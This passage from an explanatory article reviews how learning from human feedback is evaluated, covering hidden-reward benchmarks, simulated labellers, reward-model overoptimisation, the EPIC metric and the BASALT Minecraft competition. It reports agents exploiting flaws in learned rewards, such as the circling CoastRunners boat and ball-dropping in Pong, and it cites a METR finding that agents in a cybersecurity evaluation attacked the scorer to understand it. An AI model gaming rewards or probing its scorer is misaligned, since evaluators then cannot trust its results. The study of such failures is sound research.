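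Some researchers have since followed the stricter rule. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) treats the reward as unavailable and selects policies with signals from training, such as the lowest policy loss or the highest estimated reward. Under this rule, the returns of the two adversarial methods it tested, OPOLO and F-IRL, varied widely.

Some recent papers still tune against the hidden reward. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) describes an automatic search for the settings with the highest environment reward. *SynIL* (2026) reports tuning one parameter by hand to get the highest correlation with the true reward. These comparisons still have some value, since every competing algorithm can be tuned the same way, but the scores show what each algorithm can do only after the hidden reward has been used to tune it.

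### Artificial demonstrations

The feedback in these tests often comes from the hidden reward as well. Demonstrations from an expert agent trained on that reward reflect it more consistently than a person's would.

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents, using both artificial and human demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that testing only on artificial ones may favour algorithms that perform badly on human demonstrations.

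According to Shah's summary, the best loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, was different for the two kinds of demonstration. He adds that the demonstrations themselves differ, because a person's next action depends on more than the current situation and can be quite different in the same situation. Suppose someone guiding a robot hand stops to think before grasping a hammer. The recording then contains many moments when the hand stays still and a few when it moves from nearly the same position. A learner that averages these will barely move the hand, while one that treats stillness as part of the goal may never pick up the hammer.

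Such pauses could also affect state divergence, the measure that did best when Hussenot and colleagues chose settings without using the reward. An agent that paused as often as the person did would match the demonstrations more closely than one that did the task without pausing.

### Simulated labellers that make mistakes

For comparisons, researchers can at least make the simulated labeller less perfect. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around this idea because earlier work had tested methods with a labeller that always chose the clip with the higher hidden reward. They kept that labeller, called Oracle, for reference and added five others. One, called Stoc, uses the formula with β that the imitation library also uses, with β set to 1. The other four each change Oracle in one respect:

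- Mistake gives the wrong answer one time in ten, however obvious the right one is.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step further back counts 0.9 times as much, so a reward earned 20 steps before the end counts for only 12 percent of its value.
- Equal declares a tie when the two clips have similar returns.
- Skip refuses to answer when neither clip has a high enough return.

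Lee and colleagues compared two learning methods, PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE first has the agent explore without feedback, so that the labeller sees more varied clips. It also recalculates the rewards of all past experience whenever the learned reward changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks.

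Both methods generally did well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip labellers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, which can give wrong answers. A good score with a perfect labeller therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a method will do with one that makes mistakes.

The learner's assumptions help explain why Mistake does so much damage. Suppose the network correctly estimates that clip A is worth 10 more than clip B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller will then almost never choose B. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded answer, so a label of A adds almost nothing to the loss, while a mistaken label of B adds about 10. One mistaken label can therefore pull the estimates far in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a standard remedy that makes the training targets less certain, but it didn't help.

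On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE and the other method sometimes did better with Equal or Skip than with Oracle. Oracle must pick a winner even when two clips are almost identical, while Equal can show that the difference is small. So a labeller meant to be less rational may reveal more about the hidden reward than a perfect one.

Later researchers have reused these labellers. *RIME* (2024), for example, describes versions of Oracle, Equal and Mistake. Its Equal labeller labels two clips a tie when their rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current agent earns, on average, over the same length of time. As the agent improves, larger differences therefore count as ties. A human might instead become more particular once all the attempts are decent and only the details differ.

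Lee and colleagues acknowledge that any one simulated labeller may not match how people really behave, although researchers can combine several kinds of error. But even noisy or incomplete answers still come from the hidden reward, so the errors make the test harder without adding anything a person might want that the code leaves out.

B-Pref makes the labels less consistent, as real people's would be, but it still optimises all the settings separately for each task, using the hidden return as a guide. Someone using a new method with real people would have no hidden return to guide the tuning.

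### Agents that can reach the scorer

Hiding a reward also assumes that the agent can't access the program that calculates it. This is a safe assumption for a simulated robot that can only move its joints. The imitation library's wrapper may record the hidden reward in the same program, but Hopper can't read that record by moving its leg.

An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to find a reward that was left out of its observations, so testers also have to secure the scorer itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined one such case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It said that the main motive for an attack by agents during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

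## What a hidden reward can show about human intent

Suppose a test has none of these leaks and the agent still earns a high return. The result is interesting mainly for what it suggests about learning from people, and the reasoning goes like this:

1. The agent scores well on the hidden reward.
2. The learning method never saw that reward, only demonstrations or comparisons.
3. So the method can recover a goal from feedback.
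4. So it will recover the goals of people who give it feedback.

The claim that the method never saw the reward is often only partly true, because side channels and tuning reveal some information about it. The other steps also have problems, starting with what it means to score well.

### When a good score stops being good

A return measures an agent's performance at one point in its training. An agent that trains on a learned reward may later find behaviour that scores highly on the learned reward but not on the hidden one. This is called overoptimisation, and researchers can measure it only by comparing the two rewards.

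Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) made that comparison on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They blacked out the score and gave the agent a few demonstrations by an expert game tester. In most runs, a simulated labeller used the game score to compare 1.7-second clips, labelling up to 6,800 pairs over the agent's 50 million steps. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

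The learned reward normally kept changing during training because new labels kept arriving. Ibarz and colleagues also took the finished reward network from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though a fixed reward should have made learning easier. In those three games the learned reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. A researcher without the game score would have seen only the rising learned reward and might have taken it for the best run so far.

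Part of the explanation is that a comparison doesn't record how much better one clip is. Rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. The learned reward can also be slightly wrong about when a reward arrives, and an agent can exploit that. When labelling continued during training, the labeller soon saw clips of the exploit and ranked them lower. Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when the learned reward was frozen, which is a good reason to keep collecting feedback during training, at least in Atari.

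In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models. No simple code can score the quality of an answer, so they used a neural network with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward model, as the hidden reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller networks, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as learned rewards.

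They optimised against the learned rewards in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

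Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting model scores zero. A larger α makes the score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the score is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

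One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a learned reward with 12 million parameters scored a sponge highest, and the sponge's gold score was 0.48. Among 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90 compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but the tornado's gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, it scored a pothole highest, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score is erratic like this on single questions, and rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many.

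Random error in the learned reward can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. An answer that scores x above average is then truly better, on average, by

x × (variance of true score) / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is actually 1 point better than average. The true gain is smaller than the measured one, but it never becomes a loss. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mostly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the network trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the network may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping.

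Larger reward networks and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped at all. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, only had the effect of stopping training early. (Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.)

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold network of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

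σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among the possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. At best, the learner picks the relevant answer with the highest true reward, and the highest of m draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m).

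In practice, K should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. In the experiments, the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), that 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only about 40 percent. For the smallest learned reward, log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

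Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score, so they too tuned against the hidden reward. They leave tests with human preferences to future work. Gao and colleagues describe a related problem as their main limitation. Their curves show how far a learned reward departs from the gold labels, which may not match what people intend.

### Scoring the reward without the agent

A method may also score well without recovering the goal. A return depends on the learned reward and on how well reinforcement learning trained the agent to maximise it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a correct reward gets a low score if the training fails, and that a wrong reward can get a high one. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the method learns that A is best, then C, then B. The agent goes to A and looks perfect.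 If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

Their alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), measures the distance between two reward functions without training an agent. It has to ignore differences that don't matter. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes, changes of scale, constant shifts and a certain kind of shaping all leave the best policies unchanged. (The constant shift is harmless only if the agent can't change the length of an episode, as the standing Hopper showed.)

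The harmless kind of shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ is any function of the state. For example, an agent on a grid could earn 1 for each step towards the goal and lose 1 for each step away. With no discount, the rewards for walking in a circle add up to zero. The rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners did not have this form, because the boat earned points on every lap.

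EPIC first puts both rewards into a standard form that cancels the shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action taken, E means an average, and the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into the Pearson distance:

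distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Perfectly correlated rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at 0.71, and exact opposites at 1.

Gleave and colleagues tried this on PointMaze, where a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. All the feedback came from the true reward. They measured the EPIC distance of each learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table shows the agents' returns on the true reward, where less negative is better, and the EPIC distances, computed on transitions from a randomly acting agent.

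| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Agent trained alongside the reward | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The agents that AIRL trained while learning its rewards did as well as agents trained on the true reward. An ordinary hidden-reward test would have measured only this and counted both versions as successes. But a new agent trained on the same learned reward, in the same maze, failed badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable for the moves the original agent made but wrong for the different moves an untrained agent makes. A distance of 0.78 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.2 with the true reward,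 so over random moves that learned reward was slightly worse than an unrelated one.

EPIC can also be misleading. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that matched the true reward everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.02 over transitions from a random agent, which rarely reached that spot, but 0.40 over a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

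Using more varied transitions can make the standardising step depend on the learned reward's values for moves outside the training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC because these values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound, which means that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment. So it makes sense to report EPIC alongside the returns of retrained agents.

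EPIC also needs a true reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers could train a substitute on a large set of human data, but using that substitute would raise the same question as the gold network does.

### Changing the task after the demonstrations

Behavioural cloning learns no reward, so testers can't apply EPIC to it, but they can still change the conditions and see what the agent does. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) built a flat world with a small robot, coloured blocks and coloured regions. The eight tasks include pushing a block into the opposite corner, lining up all the blocks, and sorting blocks by colour or shape. A program scores each episode from 0 to 1, and all episodes of a given task variant have the same length.

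All the demonstrations for a task come from people and start from the same arrangement of objects. The test variants then change one thing at a time. Jitter moves everything by up to 5 percent of the possible range, Layout places everything at random, and other variants change the blocks' colours or shapes. Toyer and colleagues chose the demonstrations so that a human observer could work out the goal well enough to solve the variants. Each algorithm learned from ten demonstrations per task, and these were the average scores over all tasks:

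| | As demonstrated | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

In one task, each coloured region contains a block, and the robot has to push out the only block whose colour doesn't match its region. The robot drove in a similar forward arc wherever it started. It had learned a movement that happened to push out the right block in the demonstrated arrangement, so a test in that arrangement alone would have wrongly suggested that it understood the goal.

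A low score in a new setting doesn't always mean that the agent learned a different goal. Some of Toyer and colleagues' agents froze when a block had an unfamiliar colour. A frozen agent may have learned the wrong goal or lost the ability to pursue the right one. The agent that followed the red leader around the spheres was more informative because it competently did the wrong thing.

### Too few goals to choose from

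Even an agent that still does well after such changes may have had a goal that was easy to guess. For example, Toyer and colleagues note that most of the standard MuJoCo tasks only require running forward.

When an agent pursues the right goal, this is stronger evidence that its method works if there were many plausible goals. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a new method infers goals correctly, and that otherwise it picks one of the plausible goals at random. If there are two plausible goals and the agent pursues the right one, the probability that the method works rises to 67 percent. With 100 plausible goals, it rises to 99 percent.

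The objection applies to particular benchmarks more than to hidden rewards in general. A reader of Shah's newsletter proposed changing the old games, for example by having both players of Pong try to lose, or by forbidding the player to break bricks of a certain colour. The hidden reward would then favour something the game doesn't suggest. MAGICAL already does this to some extent, since the same kind of jumble may need sorting by colour or by shape, and only the demonstrations show which. But its world is tiny compared with Minecraft's, and its designers chose only goals they could score with code.

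### People in place of the simulated labeller

The hardest step to test with a hidden reward is the final one, from recovering a coded goal to recovering a person's goal. Ibarz and colleagues began to test it by having contractors compare the clips in some runs, while still scoring the agents by the game's points. Human feedback did about as well as simulated feedback in most games, better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

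The contractors mislabelled between 5 and 10 percent of the pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues gave the simulated labeller similar error rates, performance hardly dropped in most games, although it did in Montezuma's Revenge. Much of the remaining difference came from what the contractors were trying to teach. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which left some agents repeating the same useless behaviour.

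If a simulated labeller goes by the game score and never errs, a bad score means that either the learned reward doesn't fit the labels or the agent fails to maximise that reward. With human labellers, a bad score could also mean that they mislabelled clips or wanted something other than a high game score.

### When the hidden reward has a glitch

The hidden reward may be wrong. Shah and colleagues expect any hard-coded reward for a realistic task to be a rough proxy at best. An agent that exploits a glitch in the reward can outscore one that does what people want, much as code can pass all its tests and still fail review.

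The reader who suggested the new versions of Pong also asked whether such glitches were a problem for the older benchmarks. Shah replied that they would be a problem if methods that learn from human feedback tended to find them, but that these methods usually don't, because people don't give feedback that pushes the agent towards the glitch.

This is convincing when the feedback comes from people, and OpenAI's proposed remedies for the circling boat relied on the same idea. But a simulated labeller gets its preferences from the code that contains the glitch, so it would choose the circling boat's clip whenever that clip had more points.

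Ibarz and colleagues had a similar problem in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. To keep the ends of games from revealing the goal, they ran all the games together as one long episode and had the simulated labeller count a small penalty whenever a game ended. The agents never learned to surface, because the extra time to shoot enemies while staying under outweighed the penalty. In one set of runs with the full number of labels, they averaged about 500 points, compared with about 74,000 for the human demonstrations.

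Human feedback can also create loopholes that the game didn't have. None of the contractors wanted the agent to drop the ball in Pong, but their labels produced a learned reward that sometimes favoured doing so. The hidden reward helps reveal this problem because the agent loses points when it drops the ball.

Shah's reply also doesn't help an agent that behaves properly but is scored against one that doesn't. The expert that sets the top of the scale is often an agent trained directly on the hidden reward, so it has every incentive to use a glitch. If the expert had been the CoastRunners boat, which scored 20 percent higher than human players, and random play had scored about zero, the human players would have averaged 0.83 on that scale. An agent that had learned to race exactly as they did would have scored the same.

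## How BASALT replaces the reward with human judges

BASALT avoids the problem of faulty reward code by having people judge how well agents carry out four tasks in Minecraft.

### Four tasks without a reward

Code could check parts of each task, but some details would be hard for a program to check. These details appear in the instructions given to the people who recorded demonstrations, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published in *BEDD*.

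In FindCave, the agent starts on a plain and has to find a natural cave. A program that only checked whether the agent was in the dark with stone overhead would also pass an agent that had dug itself a hole. The instructions forbid digging down from the surface, so the program would also have to check how the agent got there.

In MakeWaterfall, the agent starts in steep hills with two buckets of water and must make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the picture is whatever the agent is looking at when it ends the episode. In 2021, the agent ended the episode by throwing a snowball. Code can detect that the agent emptied a bucket, but not whether the view is beautiful.

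In CreateVillageAnimalPen, the agent must build a pen next to a village house, with a gate and at least two animals of one kind inside. Most of this looks easy to code, but the agent must also not harm the village. Harm includes damaging houses, attacking villagers and taking animals from existing pens, but not levelling the ground beside a house or killing an animal of the wrong kind that has wandered into the new pen. A programmer would have to think of all these exceptions in advance.

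BuildVillageHouse is the hardest task. The agent must build a house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place, without damaging anything. Styles differ between regions, and under the instructions a house that deviates slightly from the existing ones is better than an exact copy. A program that measured similarity to the existing houses would score the exact copy highest.

Milani and colleagues used a simple measure of success for their own demonstrations. They counted a recording as successful if the player chose to end the episode, instead of dying or running out of time. This meant that a cave search that ended within two seconds, probably because of a misclick, counted as a success, while building a waterfall and then staring at it until time ran out counted as a failure. Such cases were rare among people who were trying to do the task, but an agent trained on this measure would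 quickly learn to end the episode without doing the task.

### Why the rules are so open

Entrants could even write parts of an agent's behaviour by hand. The main restriction was that they could not extract information from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the environment gave them. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the competition, gave the distance to the nearest tree as an example of forbidden information. The ban also covered training, so a team could not read from the game whether its agent was in a village and build a reward from that, even if the finished agent used only images. Shah and colleagues reasoned that people who build systems for the real world rarely have a perfect simulator to consult.

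The organisers also capped resources. In 2021, entrants could use at most four days of training on specified hardware and ten hours of live human feedback for all four tasks together. The caps prevented entrants from winning just by using the largest network and the most feedback, and made it practical for the organisers to retrain the top entries.

To catch cheating, the organisers inspected the leading teams' training code and ran it again, hiring people to supply any human feedback the code required. A team might have exceeded the computing limit or taken data from the simulator, then submitted training code that followed the rules but had not produced its agent. The organisers would have disqualified a team if the retrained agent had behaved very differently from the submitted one. According to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah,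 Wang and colleagues, 2022), they never had to disqualify a team for this reason.

MineRL Diamond, a sister competition in the same game, has a known reward function, and its organisers restrict entrants' methods to keep them from building in their own knowledge of the game. BASALT had no reward to exploit. Its organisers thought that building attractive village houses was very hard to specify, so they would have been happy to count code that did it reliably as progress. Shah and colleagues report that entrants asked hardly any questions about the rules.

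Under open rules, a BASALT ranking compares finished agents, whereas a hidden-reward test without leaks measures a learning algorithm. A team can therefore place well in BASALT with an agent that learned little from human feedback. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this tension in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, their retrospective on the 2022 competition. Stricter rules would have reduced it, but the organisers would have had to enforce limits on which methods teams could use. They kept the rules open and gave separate prizes for interesting research.

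Entrants could still use hidden rewards while developing their methods. Shah and colleagues suggested practising on a tree-chopping task from MineRL Diamond and using the task's reward to simulate comparisons, with the same β formula as the imitation library. This would let a team find bugs before paying people for comparisons.

### One match, from seed to verdict

Suppose two teams have each submitted an agent for MakeWaterfall. The organisers choose a test seed, a number from which Minecraft generates a world, and run both agents in that world. Both agents start in the same place, so neither gets an easier landscape.

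The organisers record a video of each run. In 2021, judges watched the runs at a higher resolution than the agents received. AIcrowd warned that shrinking a high-resolution image produces slightly different pixels from rendering the scene directly at low resolution, and that a neural network might react to a difference no person would notice. Entrants who worried about this could train on the shrunken images, but training would take two to three times as long.

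A judge watches both videos and fills in a form. In 2022, judges for this task recorded whether each player had created a waterfall and had ended the video looking at it. They also recorded who moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human. They then chose the left player, the right player or a draw, and wrote a reason.

An agent can win a match without doing what the description asks. For example, one judge wrote that the player on the left couldn't even climb a mountainside, while the player on the right hadn't finished the task but did seem to know how to move around.

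In 2021, visitors to the AIcrowd site could join entrants in supplying comparisons for the public leaderboard, with a lottery to encourage them. For the final scores, the organisers planned to use only paid contractors who were not competing, because entrants might be careless or vote against their rivals. In 2022, the organisers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Candidates needed at least 10,000 completed jobs, a 99 percent acceptance rate and a score of 65 percent on a short Minecraft quiz. The organisers read the judges' written reasons and discarded poor answers.

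### How TrueSkill turns verdicts into ratings

Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, designed their rating system at Microsoft to match players in online games. It represents what is known about an agent's skill as a bell curve with a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. An agent's performance in a given match varies around its skill with a standard deviation of β, and the agent with the better performance wins. Ignoring draws, the probability that A beats B is

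P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(2β² + σA² + σB²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The term β² counts twice because both performances vary.

On the usual scale, a newcomer has μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3, and β is 25/6, or about 4.2. The 2021 judges made thousands of comparisons, which reduced the typical σ to about 0.7. The square root is then 5.98, so an agent rated one point ahead wins a single match with probability Φ(1/5.98), or about 57 percent. The probability that the higher-rated agent really is more skilled doesn't depend on β and is Φ(1/0.99), or about 84 percent.

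Shah and colleagues don't report which β they used, so the 57 percent assumes the default settings of the Python package TrueSkill. Their reported uncertainty of 0.7 is a hint that they kept these defaults. The package adds a little uncertainty before each match, because human players can get better or worse between matches, and each result then removes some. When most matches are draws, the two effects balance at an uncertainty of about 0.7, and judging more matches doesn't lower it further. If Shah and colleagues did keep the defaults, part of the uncertainty they report is there to allow for changes in skill, which a finished agent can't undergo.

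After each match, the winner's mean goes up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the rule for matches without draws, in which c stands for the square root above, t is (μA − μB)/c, and φ is the height of the bell curve:

increase in μA = (σA² / c) × φ(t) / Φ(t)

One verdict between two newcomers moves each agent's rating by 4.2 points. Between two agents with equal means and uncertainties of 0.7, it moves each rating by less than 0.1, so an odd verdict late in the judging hardly matters. A surprising result moves the ratings more than an expected one.

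Draws were too common in BASALT to ignore. Milani and colleagues report that judges called a draw in 80 percent of the 2021 comparisons and in 27 to 44 percent of the 2022 ones, depending on the task. The agents had improved and the organisers had changed where they found judges, and either could explain the drop. TrueSkill predicts a draw when two performances differ by less than a set margin, which the user chooses by specifying how often draws should happen. The table shows what a one-point lead means at different margins, again with β = 25/6 and uncertainties of 0.7.

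| Expected draws between equal agents | Higher-rated agent wins | Draw | Lower-rated agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 0% | 43% |
| 10% (the package's default) | 52% | 10% | 39% |
| 40% | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| 80% | 14% | 79% | 8% |

With as many draws as in 2021, a one-point lead would show up as a win in only about one match in seven.

The ratings also help to decide which match comes next. Herbrich and colleagues observe that the most informative matches are those with the least predictable outcomes. The 2022 system therefore chose pairs that would reduce the uncertainty most, so judges spent less time comparing agents of very unequal skill. Some researchers now use TrueSkill only to choose matches. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for understanding emotions, uses it to schedule comparisons and then replaces the ratings with estimates fitted to all the comparisons at once.

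### Combining the four tasks

An agent that is good at finding caves may be bad at building, so the organisers calculated separate ratings for each task. Their first idea for combining them was to subtract the entrants' mean score on a task from each score and divide by the standard deviation. The division keeps a task with widely spread scores from dominating the average, but it creates a problem when everyone performs about equally.

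Suppose three agents score 25.0, 25.2 and 25.4 on the house task. The mean is 25.2 and the standard deviation is 0.163, so the normalised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. That looks like a wide gap, although by the formula above the best of the three would beat the worst only about 53 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues therefore set a minimum of 1 for the divisor:

normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

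The three scores become −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The final result averages four tasks, so the gap between first and last on this task contributes 0.1 to the overall difference instead of 0.61.

The minimum only affects tasks on which the entrants' scores are close together. Normalised scores are still relative to each year's entrants, so Shah and colleagues warn that scores from different years are hard to compare.

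### What human judging costs

Before the first competition, Shah and colleagues listed four weaknesses of their method: replicability, bias, explanations and variance. The scores are not perfectly replicable because new judges watching the same videos would not give exactly the same verdicts, though the organisers expected similar results. They hoped to reduce variance by showing judges examples first and running enough matches. The written reasons added in 2022 presumably made verdicts easier to explain than the follow-up questions alone did.

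Collecting more matches does not correct the judges' bias. If most judges give too much weight to smooth movement, for example, more verdicts will only reduce TrueSkill's uncertainty about a wrong ranking. That uncertainty reflects how well the ratings predict these judges' preferences, not whether the judges are looking at the right things.

The proposal estimated that evaluation would cost about $100 per submission, which was too much to repeat throughout the competition. In 2022 the organisers paid $3.75 per comparison, expecting each to take 15 minutes, though judges needed only about five minutes on average. The 3,049 comparisons in the published data cost $14,849.16 to collect, or $4.87 each. They covered 17 competitors, including two human experts and an agent that acted at random, so the average cost was about $870 per competitor over all four tasks.

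At that rate, having people judge 25 versions of a BASALT entry as thoroughly as in 2022 would cost about $22,000, and that covers only as many settings as Hussenot and colleagues' simulated practitioner tried. The expense discourages researchers from repeatedly tuning against the final judges, as they easily can with hidden rewards, but it also leaves honest researchers with little idea of whether a change helped.

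### A benchmark with fixed test worlds

With BEDD, Milani and colleagues turned the competition into a benchmark that researchers can use at any time. They published the 2022 verdicts and recordings, so judges can compare a new agent with the 17 earlier competitors without repeating all the old matches. Later agents also have a common set of opponents, which the yearly competitions lacked.

The benchmark has stricter rules than the competition. The agent may use only the image on the screen, and researchers may not alter the environments. They may simplify the agent's controls only if they do the same for every method they compare. Milani and colleagues set these rules because many researchers had claimed to solve an older Minecraft task, obtaining a diamond, after giving their agents the full game state or making the game easier. Researchers can use automated judges during development, but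 people must make the final comparisons.

Each task now has 11 fixed test seeds, so different laboratories can test their agents in identical worlds, and a poor result can no longer be attributed to an unlucky landscape. But the paper lists the seeds, so anyone can generate those worlds and learn where the caves are. An agent tuned on the 11 FindCave seeds could go straight to each cave and impress every judge without being able to find caves in other worlds.

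## What the BASALT competitions found

BASALT ran in 2021 and 2022. Both winning teams wrote large parts of their agents' behaviour by hand, and neither agent played nearly as well as people do.

### A near tie in 2021

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021. According to Shah and colleagues, only about five teams used a method of their own, and the rest modified the behavioural cloning baseline the organisers supplied. The table shows the normalised scores of the top four teams, the baseline and the last-placed team, with 0 as the average for the pool.

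| 2021 | Average | MakeWaterfall | FindCave | House | Animal pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 2.81 | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| mina | 0.05 | −0.71 | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| PA-P | −0.49 | −0.76 | −0.36 | −0.05 | −0.79 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Its scores on the other three tasks average about −0.05, and without the waterfall task it would have finished fourth, behind mina.

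Shah and colleagues thought that the top three might well have finished in a different order if they had run the judging again. The typical uncertainty of 0.7 for one agent on one task shows why. Averaging over four tasks halves it to 0.35, and the difference between two such averages has an uncertainty of 0.35 × √2, or about 0.5. KAIROS led obsidian by 0.06, so the probability that it really was the better agent is Φ(0.06/0.5), or about 55 percent. For KAIROS against NotYourRL the figure is about 60 percent, and for NotYourRL against mina, in fourth place, it is about 84 percent. (The true uncertainty is probably a little smaller, because the normalisation may have shrunk the waterfall scores.)

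The organisers were pleased that each of the top three did well on a different task, which suggested that the tasks called for different abilities. The house task did not separate the entrants, because the range of scores, from −0.12 to 0.18, was less than half as wide as the uncertainty of a single rating. Even on FindCave, which the organisers had meant to be the easiest task, the best agents succeeded far less often than people do.

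### How the 2021 winners worked

KAIROS built its agent around a state machine, a program that moves between fixed stages according to hand-written rules. The program chose the next stage using a neural network that sorted what the agent saw into twelve classes, such as caves, mountains, animals and water. People labelled about 82,000 images to train the network. The program also estimated the agent's position from the agent's actions and Minecraft's walking speed of about 4.3 metres per second.

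A second network, trained on the demonstrations, steered the agent to a good place for the waterfall, pen or house. The team masked every action except movement in this network's training data, and wrote scripts for behaviour that the agent couldn't learn directly from the data. In FindCave, for example, a script threw the snowball that ended the episode once the first network was confident that the agent was in a cave. KAIROS also won the prize for the most human-like agent. Judges for that prize compared the same kind of videos but answered a different question.

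The obsidian team used only demonstrations. Its algorithm, IQ-Learn, estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and both a reward function and a policy can be derived from those estimates. The team gave the network a memory, which helped it sustain actions such as swimming. In the waterfall task, memory also let the agent stay nearby after pouring the water and then end the episode, whereas agents without memory tended to wander off. The team used the same method on all four tasks, changing only a few settings.

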